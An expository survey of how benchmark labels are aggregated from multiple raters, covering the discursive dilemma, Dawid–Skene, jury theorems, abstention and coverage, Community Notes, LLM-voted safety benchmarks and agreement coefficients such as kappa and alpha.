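Each rater has applied the policy correctly to his or her own answers. Yet each criterion has majority support, while a majority rejects the label that follows from them. Kornhauser and Sager described this pattern in 1993 for a court of three judges, who must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. The reply is labelled dangerous advice if the group votes on the criteria and derives the label from them, but not if it votes on the label directly.

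With three required criteria, a majority can accept each criterion while every voter rejects the conclusion. In one of List and Pettit's examples, employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. A majority accepts each of these points, but every employee rejects one of them and so votes against the purchase. The reply that all three raters called "harmful", although each fault was denied by two of them, is the reverse case if the raters share the broad definition, under which one fault is enough.

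The raters in the table agree completely on what "dangerous advice" means, so clearer guidelines would not remove the conflict. A different voting rule would not remove it entirely either. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers that includes everything those answers imply if the rule also works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements, treats all raters alike, and treats all questions alike.

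Exactly two of the three raters above support each of these statements: "the reply is wrong", "the reply could injure someone", and "the first two statements are not both true". A rule that treats all raters alike and all questions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the accepted statements contradict each other. If it rejects them, it must accept that the first two are both true, because it has to answer every question. It must then accept "the reply is wrong", which it has already rejected.

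In practice, every rule has a drawback. Voting on the criteria and deriving the label from the results treats the questions unequally, because nobody counts the votes on the label. Expert adjudication treats the raters unequally. A high enough supermajority threshold avoids contradictions but leaves some questions unanswered. List and Pettit report that, with *k* questions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* is always enough to avoid contradictions. For the three questions in the table, more than two thirds of the raters would have to agree, which means all three.

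The conflict also disappears if the raters can be put in an order such that, for every question, those who say yes are all at one end. Raters who differ only in how strict they are would meet this condition, and with an odd number of them, the majority's answers would be those of the middle rater. The three raters in the table cannot be ordered this way. Each disagrees with the other two on one of the three questions, so each would have to be at one end of the order, but there are only two ends for three raters.

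Voting on the criteria seems better for a benchmark that tests whether models can apply a written policy, because the policy makes the label depend on those criteria. This method also records which criterion decided the label. The drawback is a gold label that two of the three raters rejected. Benchmarks that collect people's own opinions usually have no agreed list of criteria to vote on, so their builders have little choice but to count votes on the label.

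### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Plurality and majority rules normally give careful and careless raters the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an alternative for patient records, where doctors can make errors and nobody knows the true answer. Their model takes a table of which rater gave which label to which item, and estimates both the probability of each label for every item and each rater's typical errors.

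Those errors are recorded in a *confusion matrix*, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each label the rater might give. The entry $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ to an item whose true label is $k$. A perfect rater has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The model also estimates $\pi_k$, the share of all items whose true label is $k$. If $z_i$ is the true label of item $i$ and $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave it, then

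$$\Pr(z_i = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

The product covers every rater who labelled the item. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two labels, where 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters label an item 1 and the third labels it 2.

| Rater | Label given | Probability of giving it if the truth is 1 | Probability of giving it if the truth is 2 |
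|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing each product by their sum gives category 1 a probability of 0.11, although it won the vote two to one. The probability is low because category 2 is more common to begin with, the first two raters often mistake it for category 1, and the third rarely mistakes category 1 for category 2.

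With real data, nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance, so Dawid and Skene estimate them with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps.

1. Treat the current confusion matrices and label shares as correct, and use the formula above to calculate the probability of each label for every item.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate the confusion matrices and label shares.

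If $T_{ik}$ is the probability from step 1 that item $i$ has true label $k$, step 2 sets

$$\theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_{ij}=l} T_{ik}}{\sum_{i \in I_j} T_{ik}}$$

where $I_j$ is the set of items that rater $j$ labelled. In words, this is the share of the items that probably belong to category $k$ to which the rater gave label $l$. A common way to start is to use each label's share of the votes as its probability. The steps then repeat until the estimates stop changing much. One free implementation, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid_skene.DawidSkene*, allows up to 100 rounds by default.

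The method needs raters who have labelled many items. It can do little for the forum post if each of the 100 commenters appears in the data only once, because one verdict is almost no evidence of a person's habits. It is also uncommon. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Most of those that combined judgements used majority voting, and only three datasets reported a probabilistic method of this kind.

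There is good evidence that the Dawid–Skene model works when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters, some of them adversarial, with three, five or seven votes per item. The model recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. The advantage was about half as large without the adversarial raters. It grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Majority voting cannot correct for this imbalance, which Dawid–Skene can represent in a confusion matrix.

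The simulation gave every item a true label and generated the votes from it, so it could not test whether real items have one. Results on real data are less uniform. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) compares the methods by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each category equally. Dawid–Skene did better than majority voting on a medical dataset (0.900 against 0.863) but slightly worse on the ZCus dataset (0.784 against 0.801). On a spam dataset with about 23 raters per item, both methods scored 0.469.

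### How a minority reading comes to look like error

Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two further assumptions, that a rater's behaviour stays constant and that their response to an item depends only on the item's true label. The model therefore cannot represent a rater who labels most toxic comments like everyone else but consistently labels one kind differently. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Raters who share a minority definition violate this assumption because they disagree with the majority on the same items.

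In an invented example, most raters in a large pool call a comment toxic if it is insulting, while a minority call it toxic if it could incite violence. Everyone applies their own definition carefully. The two definitions agree on 60% of the comments that the majority labels toxic and 60% of those it labels not toxic. Because the model infers the true labels mostly from the majority's ratings, it will estimate that the minority raters are right about 60% of the time. Suppose it estimates 95% for the majority raters, who make occasional slips.

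Three of the five raters assigned to a politely worded call for violence happen to belong to the minority. They label it toxic, and the other two do not. A majority vote would return "toxic". In Dawid–Skene, each minority vote multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, while each majority vote divides them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If both labels are equally common, the final odds are 1.5³ to 19², which gives "toxic" a probability of about 1%. The three raters were careful, but their votes count for little because people who share their definition are outnumbered elsewhere in the data. If the two definitions had agreed on only half of the comments, the minority's votes would have had no more weight than coin tosses.

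Dawid–Skene tends to apply the dominant definition throughout, which is an advantage for some benchmarks. Under a majority vote, the definition may change from one item to the next, because different raters usually label different items. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels for subjective tasks may be internally inconsistent for this kind of reason. If a benchmark's written policy is about insults, its makers want the dominant definition applied to every item. But Dawid–Skene selects the definition that best accounts for the votes, without checking it against the policy. Passonneau and Carpenter describe an extreme version of this limit, in which so many raters deliberately give wrong answers that the model cannot tell which answers are correct.

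Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar situation with 150 raters, about 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. The groups held different true opinions on some of the 500 items, and each item received five labels. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related models still recovered the majority's opinion but missed the minority's more and more often, because one label cannot match two opposed opinions. MACE's estimates of rater reliability had a correlation of only 0.58 with the raters' true reliability. Ivey and colleagues warn that someone using such a model could mistake good raters for poor ones.

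The NUTMEG model estimates a separate true label for each group of raters. In its developers' tests on simulated raters, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability. The model requires each rater's group as an input, and it assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label if they tried. The simulated raters met both requirements by design, but real groups based on age or politics might not, particularly if people of the same age use different definitions of "toxic".

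Reliability estimates can also overrate raters who make no effort. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested filters meant to remove such raters, including some who always gave the same answer. On subjective tasks, a rater who always picks the most common answer can agree with the others fairly often. The CrowdTruth filter failed to remove these raters. MACE detected them in one dataset but overestimated their competence in another, where most answers clustered around the same value. The filters were instead liable to remove people whose honest answers were far from the average.

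It would help to know whether a task has one true label before choosing a model that assumes it does. Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic that assesses whether a set of judgements looks more like noisy reports of one shared truth or like reports of truths that differ between raters. They recommend using it to help decide whether to combine the judgements at all.

### When a majority is likely to be right

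*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) relates these methods to *epistemic voting*, which assumes that a correct answer exists and looks for the rule most likely to find it. The oldest argument for majority voting on these grounds is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem applies to a vote between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters decide. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

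$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{m} p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

This probability rises with *n* and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. *Epistemic democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to plurality votes among several options. In such votes, voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option.

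The theorem strongly supports majority voting on a question such as whether a photograph contains a bird, provided that the raters work separately and the photograph is reasonably clear. Forum verdicts are much further from meeting its conditions. Commenters can read one another's replies, and some may follow the most popular one. Even if they voted secretly, their votes would not be independent, because everyone who judges a quarrel on the forum has read the same account, written by one of the people involved. If that account leaves out something important, most readers will make the same mistake, and adding more readers will not correct it.

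The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. If "at fault" only means that most forum users would blame the poster, the majority is right by definition, and the comments are a sample of opinion. More comments would give a better estimate of that opinion, and a benchmark can legitimately record it. But the theorem then gives no reason to think the forum is right about who behaved badly.

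Adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate only if a randomly chosen rater is more likely than not to give the correct label. Raters who answer different questions can fail this condition even if each is good at answering their own. Suppose 60% of raters judge whether a comment is insulting, 40% judge whether it could incite violence, and all of them are right about their own question 90% of the time. If a comment is insulting but harmless, a randomly chosen rater will call it toxic with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the benchmark is supposed to measure incitement, the correct label is "not toxic", and a randomly chosen rater has only a 42% chance of giving it. Adding raters then makes the label more consistent but less likely to be correct, since a majority of five would be right about 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 5% of the time.

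The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in politics. In a presidential election, some voters may be judging which candidate would best promote the public good, while others are judging which would best satisfy citizens' preferences. According to the entry, ambiguous questions like this are often a bigger problem than a lack of correct answers, and jury theorems could still apply once someone resolves the ambiguity.

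Something similar seems to have happened with one of the picture items in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. The picture showed a dog playing with a football, and the statement was that the dog is happy. Two raters chose "entailment", because a dog at play is most likely happy. Three chose "neutral", because it is hard to say whether a dog is happy. The instructions reserved "entailment" for statements that are definitely true, but the two raters apparently accepted one that was very probable. Each rater had given the same label when judging a written description of the scene, so carelessness is unlikely. The majority label is "neutral", which fits the instructions, but adding two more raters like the first two would have changed it to "entailment".

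### New votes on old labels

The same study shows how often published labels match a new majority vote. Its 225 picture items came from e-SNLI-VE, an existing dataset that gives each item a single label. The researchers chose 75 items with each of the three labels, collected five new judgements per item, and took the majority.

| Original label | Items | Same label after the new vote | Share kept |
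|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 75 | 62 | 82.67% |
| Entailment | 75 | 52 | 69.33% |
| Neutral | 75 | 53 | 70.67% |

Of the 225 items, 58 (about a quarter) lost their original label. Most of the "entailment" and "contradiction" items that changed became "neutral", 17 from "entailment" and 11 from "contradiction". Few items switched between "entailment" and "contradiction". This suggests that raters rarely saw opposite things in a picture and more often disagreed about how much evidence a definite answer needs.

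The aggregation rule cannot explain all of these changes, because the raters were different too. Most of the new raters were computer science students or researchers, and few were native speakers of English. The researchers had also picked statements originally judged neutral against a text, because earlier work had found such items especially sensitive to replacing the text with a picture. Labels in a random sample from the dataset would probably have changed less.

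The new labels are not necessarily better than the old ones. On 57 of the 225 items, the winning label had three of the five votes, so it would have lost its majority if one of those three raters had answered differently. Another eight items had no majority.

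## Abstentions and discarded items

A benchmark's makers have to decide what to do when no label gets enough votes, when a rater declines to judge an item, and when a tested model declines to answer. These cases happen at different stages and change the score in different ways, though papers sometimes report them all as missing data.

Raters may decline to label an item because it leaves out important information, as users of r/AmItheAsshole do when they ask for more. An aggregation rule returns no label when the votes fall short of its threshold. A tested model may refuse a question, answer "I don't know", or produce an answer that the scoring program cannot read.

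Benchmark makers usually drop an abstention, count it as wrong, treat it as a separate class, or prevent it by forcing a choice.

| Treatment | A rater declines | The rule returns no label | The tested model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | The remaining votes decide, so fewer votes are enough to win | The item leaves the benchmark, which usually makes the test easier | Accuracy covers only the questions the model answered |
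| Count as wrong | The abstention counts against every label, so winning takes more support | Every model fails the item, so all scores fall | Declining costs as much as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing |
| Count as a class | "Unclear" can win the vote | "No consensus" becomes a label that a model can match | The model gains credit if the gold label says it should decline |
| Force a choice | A doubtful rater adds a guess to the votes | A tie-break or lower threshold supplies a weakly supported label | Lucky guesses raise the score |

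Suppose a model is given 100 yes/no questions, answers 70 and gets 63 right. If the benchmark drops the other 30, the model's accuracy is 90%. If it counts them as wrong, the accuracy is 63%. If the model had to answer all 100 and guessed at random on those 30, it would score about 78%. If the gold labels mark 20 of the 30 as unanswerable, and the benchmark gives credit for declining those and counts the other 10 as wrong, the accuracy is 83%.

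### Why a score needs its coverage

*Coverage* is the share of items that receive a label and stay in the benchmark for scoring. Raising the voting threshold usually lowers it.

Suppose a benchmark starts with 1,000 items and drops 200 for lack of consensus. A model matches the gold label on 90% of the other 800, or 720 items. If it would have been wrong on all 200 dropped items, its accuracy on the full set would be 72%. If it would have been right on all of them, its accuracy would be 92%. In general, with coverage *c* and accuracy *a* on the covered items,

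$$ca \le \text{accuracy on all items} \le ca + (1 - c)$$

The distance between the bounds is 1 − *c*, here 20 percentage points, however well the model does on the covered items.

A second model that matches 87% of the same 800 labels gets 696 right, 24 fewer than the first model. It would be ahead overall if it got at least 25 more of the 200 dropped items right than the first model. For example, if the second model got 140 of them right and the first got 110, their overall accuracies would be 83.6% and 83.0%. Such a large gap on contested items is possible if the first model's strength is in clear cases.

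The extremes of the range are unlikely, but a model will probably match fewer labels on the dropped items than on the rest because raters disagreed about them, so 90% is likely to be too high for the full set. The calculation also assumes that each dropped item has a correct label. If raters split because both readings are defensible, there may be no accuracy on all 1,000 items to estimate. In either case, reporting "90% accuracy at 80% coverage" makes it clear that the benchmark left items out, which readers could miss if they saw only "90% accuracy".

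The range can be very wide. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge 600 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, with one solution in each pair from a model trained with their method and the other from a baseline. The paper reports that the new method won 56.7% of the 247 pairs with a clear winner. The excluded pairs include ties and 166 pairs on which fewer than five of the judge's eight repeated verdicts agreed. Of all 600 pairs, the new method won 23%, the baseline won 18%, and 59% had no winner. If every excluded pair had a better solution, the method's true win rate could be anywhere from 23% to 82%.

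### Community Notes, a rule built to abstain

Some rules are designed to leave most items without a verdict. Community Notes lets users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the main rating model. It codes the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 means "helpful", and predicts it as

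$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model infers from the ratings. If both are on the same side, their product is positive, so the model predicts a good rating, and that rating does little to raise $i_n$. The fitting procedure penalises a large $i_n$ five times as heavily as a large $f_n$, so the model tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint where possible.

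To appear on X, a note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 and an $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it has to pass several further checks. The penalty also makes the threshold depend on the number of ratings, *k*. If $\bar{r}$ is the average amount by which a note's ratings exceed what the rest of the model predicts, then

$$i_n \approx \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

A note with an average of 0.5 would score about 0.35 after 20 ratings and reach 0.40 only after 36. This protects X from publishing a note based on a few enthusiastic ratings, but it delays good notes that few people have rated. Near the threshold, a new rating that supports the note can even pull its score below 0.40 if the rating exceeds the prediction by less than 0.40.

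Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings". With enough ratings from people of different views, the status changes to "currently rated helpful" or "currently rated not helpful", and X shows the notes rated helpful. Either verdict can change until X locks the status two weeks after someone writes the note. For example, new ratings can return a displayed note to "needs more ratings", as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains.

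According to Laprevotte, X shows 9% of notes. The other 91% includes notes judged "not helpful", so the undecided share must be smaller, but it is still large. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review looked at almost two million notes and reported that the vast majority were never displayed and stayed in "needs more ratings".

Many notes remain undecided because they receive too few ratings, although the article attributes this to disagreement between raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that passed every check in the main model except the threshold for $i_n$. About a third (33.7%) already had high enough average support and needed only more ratings of the same kind. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no further ratings from eligible users after the first day. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the ratings on about 757,000 notes written in 2026 were "helpful",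 so the low share of displayed notes does not mean that users dislike most notes.

Coverage also varies by language and over time. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, found that 5.83% of Polish notes and 6.86% of Dutch notes reached "helpful" status, the lowest shares among the fifteen languages with more than 1,000 notes. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the share of notes that reach this status has broadly declined since May 2024.

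### Undecided notes in research and benchmarks

Researchers who use these statuses have to decide whether to count an undecided note as a failure. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared 1,614 notes written by AI with 1,332 written by people. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting every note with few ratings as a failure therefore makes the AI look worse, partly because fewer people rated its notes. Dropping these notes removes that problem but limits the comparison to notes that received more ratings.

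Dropping undecided notes can also make delays look shorter. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) measures the average time from a note's creation to its first verdict, leaving out notes that never received one.

Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) turned the statuses into an AI benchmark in *COMMUNITYNOTES*. They collected notes on 104,966 posts from 2021 to 2024, removed every note with the status "needs more ratings", and asked models to predict whether each remaining note was helpful. Most models had F1 scores above 0.88 out of 1, and the best scored 0.920 on English notes and 0.928 on notes in other languages. Xing and colleagues conclude that the task is relatively easy.

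Deleting the notes on which X's rule reached no verdict probably makes the benchmark easier, because it removes the most divisive notes, along with those that too few people rated. It also changes the balance of the labels. On 64% of the posts in the dataset, every remaining note is "helpful", although Xing and colleagues report that more than 90% of all notes never appear on X. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a newly written note, which is likely to stay undecided. Testing that would require "undecided" as a third label, preferably split into notes with few ratings and notes with conflicting ones.

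*Better with Experience* (2026) evaluates AI-written notes on health claims using an automatic judge that must give every note a verdict. The judge labels a note "not helpful" if it fails any of four checks on length, evidence, accuracy and usefulness. This label does not distinguish notes that readers would reject from notes they would disagree about.

### SuiChat-CN: 17 models vote on suicide risk

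Consensus rules can also leave items unlabelled when the raters are language models. In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for assessing suicide risk in Chinese group chats. To label more conversations than people could, they had 17 models assign each of 11,189 conversations to one of six categories, from irrelevant to encouraging suicide. A conversation kept its label only if at least two thirds of the models that voted had chosen it.

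Refusals and answers that the researchers' program could not read did not count as votes. A label needed 12 votes if all 17 models voted, but only nine if the four models that abstained most often all abstained. Those nine would be 69% of the votes cast but 53% of the panel.

The rule returned a label for 7,148 conversations, or 63.9% of the collection. Wang and colleagues excluded the other 4,041 from training and evaluation and reserved them for human review. A model that matched every accepted label could therefore be anywhere from 63.9% to 100% accurate on the full collection.

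In the excluded conversations, the leading label had on average 47.9% of the votes cast. Wang and colleagues say that this validates the two-thirds cut-off, but the average had to be below the cut-off because they excluded only conversations below it. The average does indicate that most of these conversations were not close to the cut-off. The median was 49.2%, so a simple majority rule would still have left at least half of them without a label.

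The exclusions matter for a safety test because they probably remove many of the hardest cases to judge. Wang and colleagues describe the excluded conversations as the most ambiguous boundary cases, such as those between thinking about suicide and discussing a method. Among the conversations they kept, agreement was also weaker on serious categories. The voting models were unanimous on 18.2% of the irrelevant conversations but only 3.7% of those labelled as suicide attempts.

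The way abstentions are scored can reverse the ranking of two voters. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 65% of the conversations and agreed with the accepted label on 84.7% of those it voted on. Gemma-2-9B voted on every conversation and agreed 56.9% of the time. If abstentions counted as wrong, DeepSeek-R1's score would fall to roughly 30%, below Gemma's. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may abstain when it is unsure, but they recorded refusals and unreadable answers under the same code, so some of its abstentions may only be formatting failures. High agreement did not require abstaining, since other models voted on every conversation and agreed with the accepted label nearly 90% of the time.

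The benchmark also drops abstentions by the models it tests. Its accuracy figures for each risk category cover only answers that the scoring program could read, and the results table omits the number of unreadable answers for each model.

### What an empty "ambiguous" category shows

A benchmark's category for undecided items may end up empty. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, collected 3,133 prompts for testing whether models refuse harmful requests. Five language models labelled each prompt as a request for a working program ("code") or for information ("knowledge"). A prompt received whichever label got at least three votes, or "ambiguous" if neither did. Young and Moody report that no prompt was labelled ambiguous.

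This result provides almost no information about how clear the prompts were. When five raters choose between two labels, one label always gets at least three votes, so a prompt could be labelled "ambiguous" only if at least one vote was missing because of an error or refusal. Young and Moody write that they intended the rule to identify prompts near the boundary, but 124 prompts with a three-to-two split and no missing votes received ordinary labels.

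Young and Moody had also considered a scheme with two more labels, "mixed" and "unclear". In a pilot, the models agreed less often with these labels available, mostly because they disagreed about which prompts were "mixed". Young and Moody rejected the scheme partly for that reason, and partly because they considered the distinction inherently binary and one-word answers easier to process. These may be good reasons given the benchmark's purpose, but agreement was higher without the extra labels at least partly because the models could not mark a prompt as fitting both remaining labels.

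The category may not have been empty. Young and Moody (2026) state in *Code as a Weapon*, a paper on an expanded second version, that the first version had 98 ambiguous prompts. The original paper lists 98 prompts on which two models' votes were missing and the leading label had two or three votes. The match suggests that the original paper counted a majority of the available votes as a consensus, even when that majority was fewer than three votes, but neither paper explains the discrepancy.

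The second version has 6,675 prompts, and four of its five raters are new. Four prompts were ambiguous, all of them requests for games or apps that promote something harmful. On each, the model gpt-oss-120b gave no vote and the other four raters split two to two. Another 318 prompts split three to two and received a label, so a contested prompt counted as ambiguous only when a vote was missing.

Young and Moody's own robustness check shows the same thing. When they left out one of the five models and required three votes from the remaining four, 179 of the same prompts became ambiguous, because an even number of raters can tie. Requiring four matching votes from the original five would leave 332 prompts, or 5%, without a label. That figure would be a more useful measure of how many prompts are contested than the count of four prompts.

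A content filter at the company serving gpt-oss-120b blocked 123 of the prompts, leaving the model without a vote on them. The missing votes were concentrated in one source of 520 mostly explicit harmful requests, which accounted for 115 of the blocked prompts. Young and Moody's consensus rule ignores the missing vote, while their agreement coefficient leaves out the whole prompt. When they report how often gpt-oss-120b chose "code", they keep the blocked prompts in the total, which gives 73.7%. Without those prompts, the figure would be 75.1%. The difference is small here, but it would grow with the number of refusals.

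### When declining is the correct answer

Some benchmarks test abstention. AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions and labels each question by whether a model should decline to answer it, for example because essential information is missing. A model can err by answering too readily or declining too often, and the labels can also be wrong.

Li and colleagues audited the labels in 2026 by running four models on 35,641 of the questions and counting those on which all four contradicted the label. All four did so on 445 of 1,367 questions in a subset of moral dilemmas (32.6%) and 913 of 2,807 in a subset of medical questions (32.5%), compared with 0.9% in a set of school mathematics problems.

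Li and colleagues caution that the models' joint disagreement with a label is "not a formal proof that a label is wrong", but they consider it a strong reason to check the item by hand. The caution is justified because the models may share mistakes. They trained all four with their own method, using comparisons labelled by the same larger model, and three of the four belong to the same model family. The models may also all answer too readily. With an ordinary prompt, one of them declined only 51.8% of the questions that a model should decline according to AbstentionBench. If the others have the same weakness, the four will jointly contradict many correct labels.

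The individual questions are better evidence. In the moral dilemmas, the model is told to reply only "A" or "B" and not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot", yet many of these questions are labelled as ones where it should abstain. One asks whether to help a friend unload a van full of stolen art. All four models chose to refuse the friend, and AbstentionBench counts this as an error because they did not abstain. In the medical subset, all but the first sentence of the patient's history was deleted to try to make the questions unanswerable. One of them asks which operation removes the entire breast, which anyone who knows the word "mastectomy" can answer without the history. These examples show that some labels are indefensible, but not how many of the 1,358 contradicted labels in the two subsets are wrong.

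Li and colleagues then removed both subsets, leaving 31,750 of the 35,935 questions (88%), and recalculated the scores. They report that F1 rose by 3 to 9 points for every training method. Some increase was likely whether or not the labels were wrong, because the removed subsets were those on which their models most often contradicted the labels. They argue that bad labels had obscured differences between training methods, but the evidence is mixed. With an ordinary prompt, their method's F1 rose from 66.4 to 71.6 and the standard method's from 60.8 to 66.0, so the gap stayed at 5.6 points. They used the full benchmark for their main results so that other researchers could compare scores.

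## What agreement statistics show about a label

The agreement coefficients in benchmark papers measure reliability. They don't show whether raters mean the same thing by a label, since raters can agree closely without a shared meaning and disagree often despite having one. To find out whether they share a meaning, researchers need data that most benchmarks don't collect, especially repeated judgements from the same people.

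### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest statistic is *percentage agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items with matching labels}}{\text{all items}}$$

With more than two raters, researchers can average this over all pairs. Some matches are coincidences, since two raters who tossed coins would agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if the raters had chosen their labels independently:

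$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c a_c b_c$$

Here $a_c$ is the share of items that the first rater labelled $c$, and $b_c is the same share for the second rater. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is based on disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{\sum_{c \neq k} n_c n_k}{n(n-1)}$$

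For two raters choosing between unordered labels, $D_o$ is the share of items on which they disagree. $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset differ, where $n$ is the total number of labels and $n_c$ is the number of times label $c$ was given. Alpha also works with more than two raters, ordered scales and missing labels, which makes it convenient for crowd data.

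Alpha and kappa are not quite equivalent for two raters with complete data and unordered labels, although James (2026) describes them that way in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label proportions, while alpha pools them. Suppose a lenient rater calls 70 of 100 comments toxic, and a strict one calls only 30 toxic, all among those 70. They agree on 60 comments. Kappa is 0.31 and alpha is 0.20, so the difference in strictness lowers alpha more than kappa.

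### Ninety per cent agreement and a negative kappa

Suppose two raters check 100 comments for threats. Both say "no" to 90 of them. Of the other ten, the first rater says "yes" to five and the second says "yes" to the other five. They agree on 90% of the comments. But each says "yes" to 5% and "no" to 95%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

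Other coefficients make different assumptions about chance agreement. Bennett's S assumes all labels are equally likely, and Gwet's AC1 uses a formula that is less sensitive to a rare label.

| Statistic | Value for the 100 comments |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 |
| Bennett's S | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 |

The low kappa is a useful warning if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can find threats, because the raters never agreed on a single threat. Researchers often call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and treat the low value as an artefact. Calculating agreement separately for each label helps, because it shows that none of the ten "yes" labels had a match from the other rater, while 180 of the 190 "no" labels (95%) did.

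Kappa's drawback here is that it depends on very few items. If the raters had both said "yes" to four of the ten disputed comments and disagreed on the other six, with each saying "yes" to three, percentage agreement would have risen only from 90% to 94%, but kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.54.

This also happens with real labels. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning, two sets of scores for the form of summaries were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. On another measure, where the values were well spread, kappa was 0.91 with one common weighting and 0.85 with another.

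*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports a kappa of exactly 0 where one of its two annotators always chose the more common label. If one rater always says "correct", the observed and expected agreement both equal the other rater's share of "correct" labels, so kappa is always 0 as long as the other rater varies at all. The paper relies instead on percentage agreement and AC1, which were both high. However, they would also be high for someone who marked everything correct without reading it, if nearly everything was in fact correct, so the labels of a rater who never varies cannot show whether that person would have noticed a mistake.

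Kappa values from datasets with different proportions of labels aren't directly comparable either. Suppose two raters share a definition and each mislabels 5% of items at random. They agree on 90.5% of items however many are truly toxic, but kappa is 0.81 if half are toxic and 0.45 if 5% are. This is one reason to be wary of the common scale that calls some values "moderate" and others "substantial". James notes that its thresholds are not universally accepted. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* considers coefficients that give partial credit for near misses even harder to interpret, but more suitable for many annotation tasks.

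### One rater's reliability and the pooled label's

Kappa and alpha normally measure how well individual raters agree, but most benchmarks score models against a label pooled from several raters. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) points out that the pooled label is more reliable than a single rating, so papers that report only agreement between individuals understate the reliability of their data.

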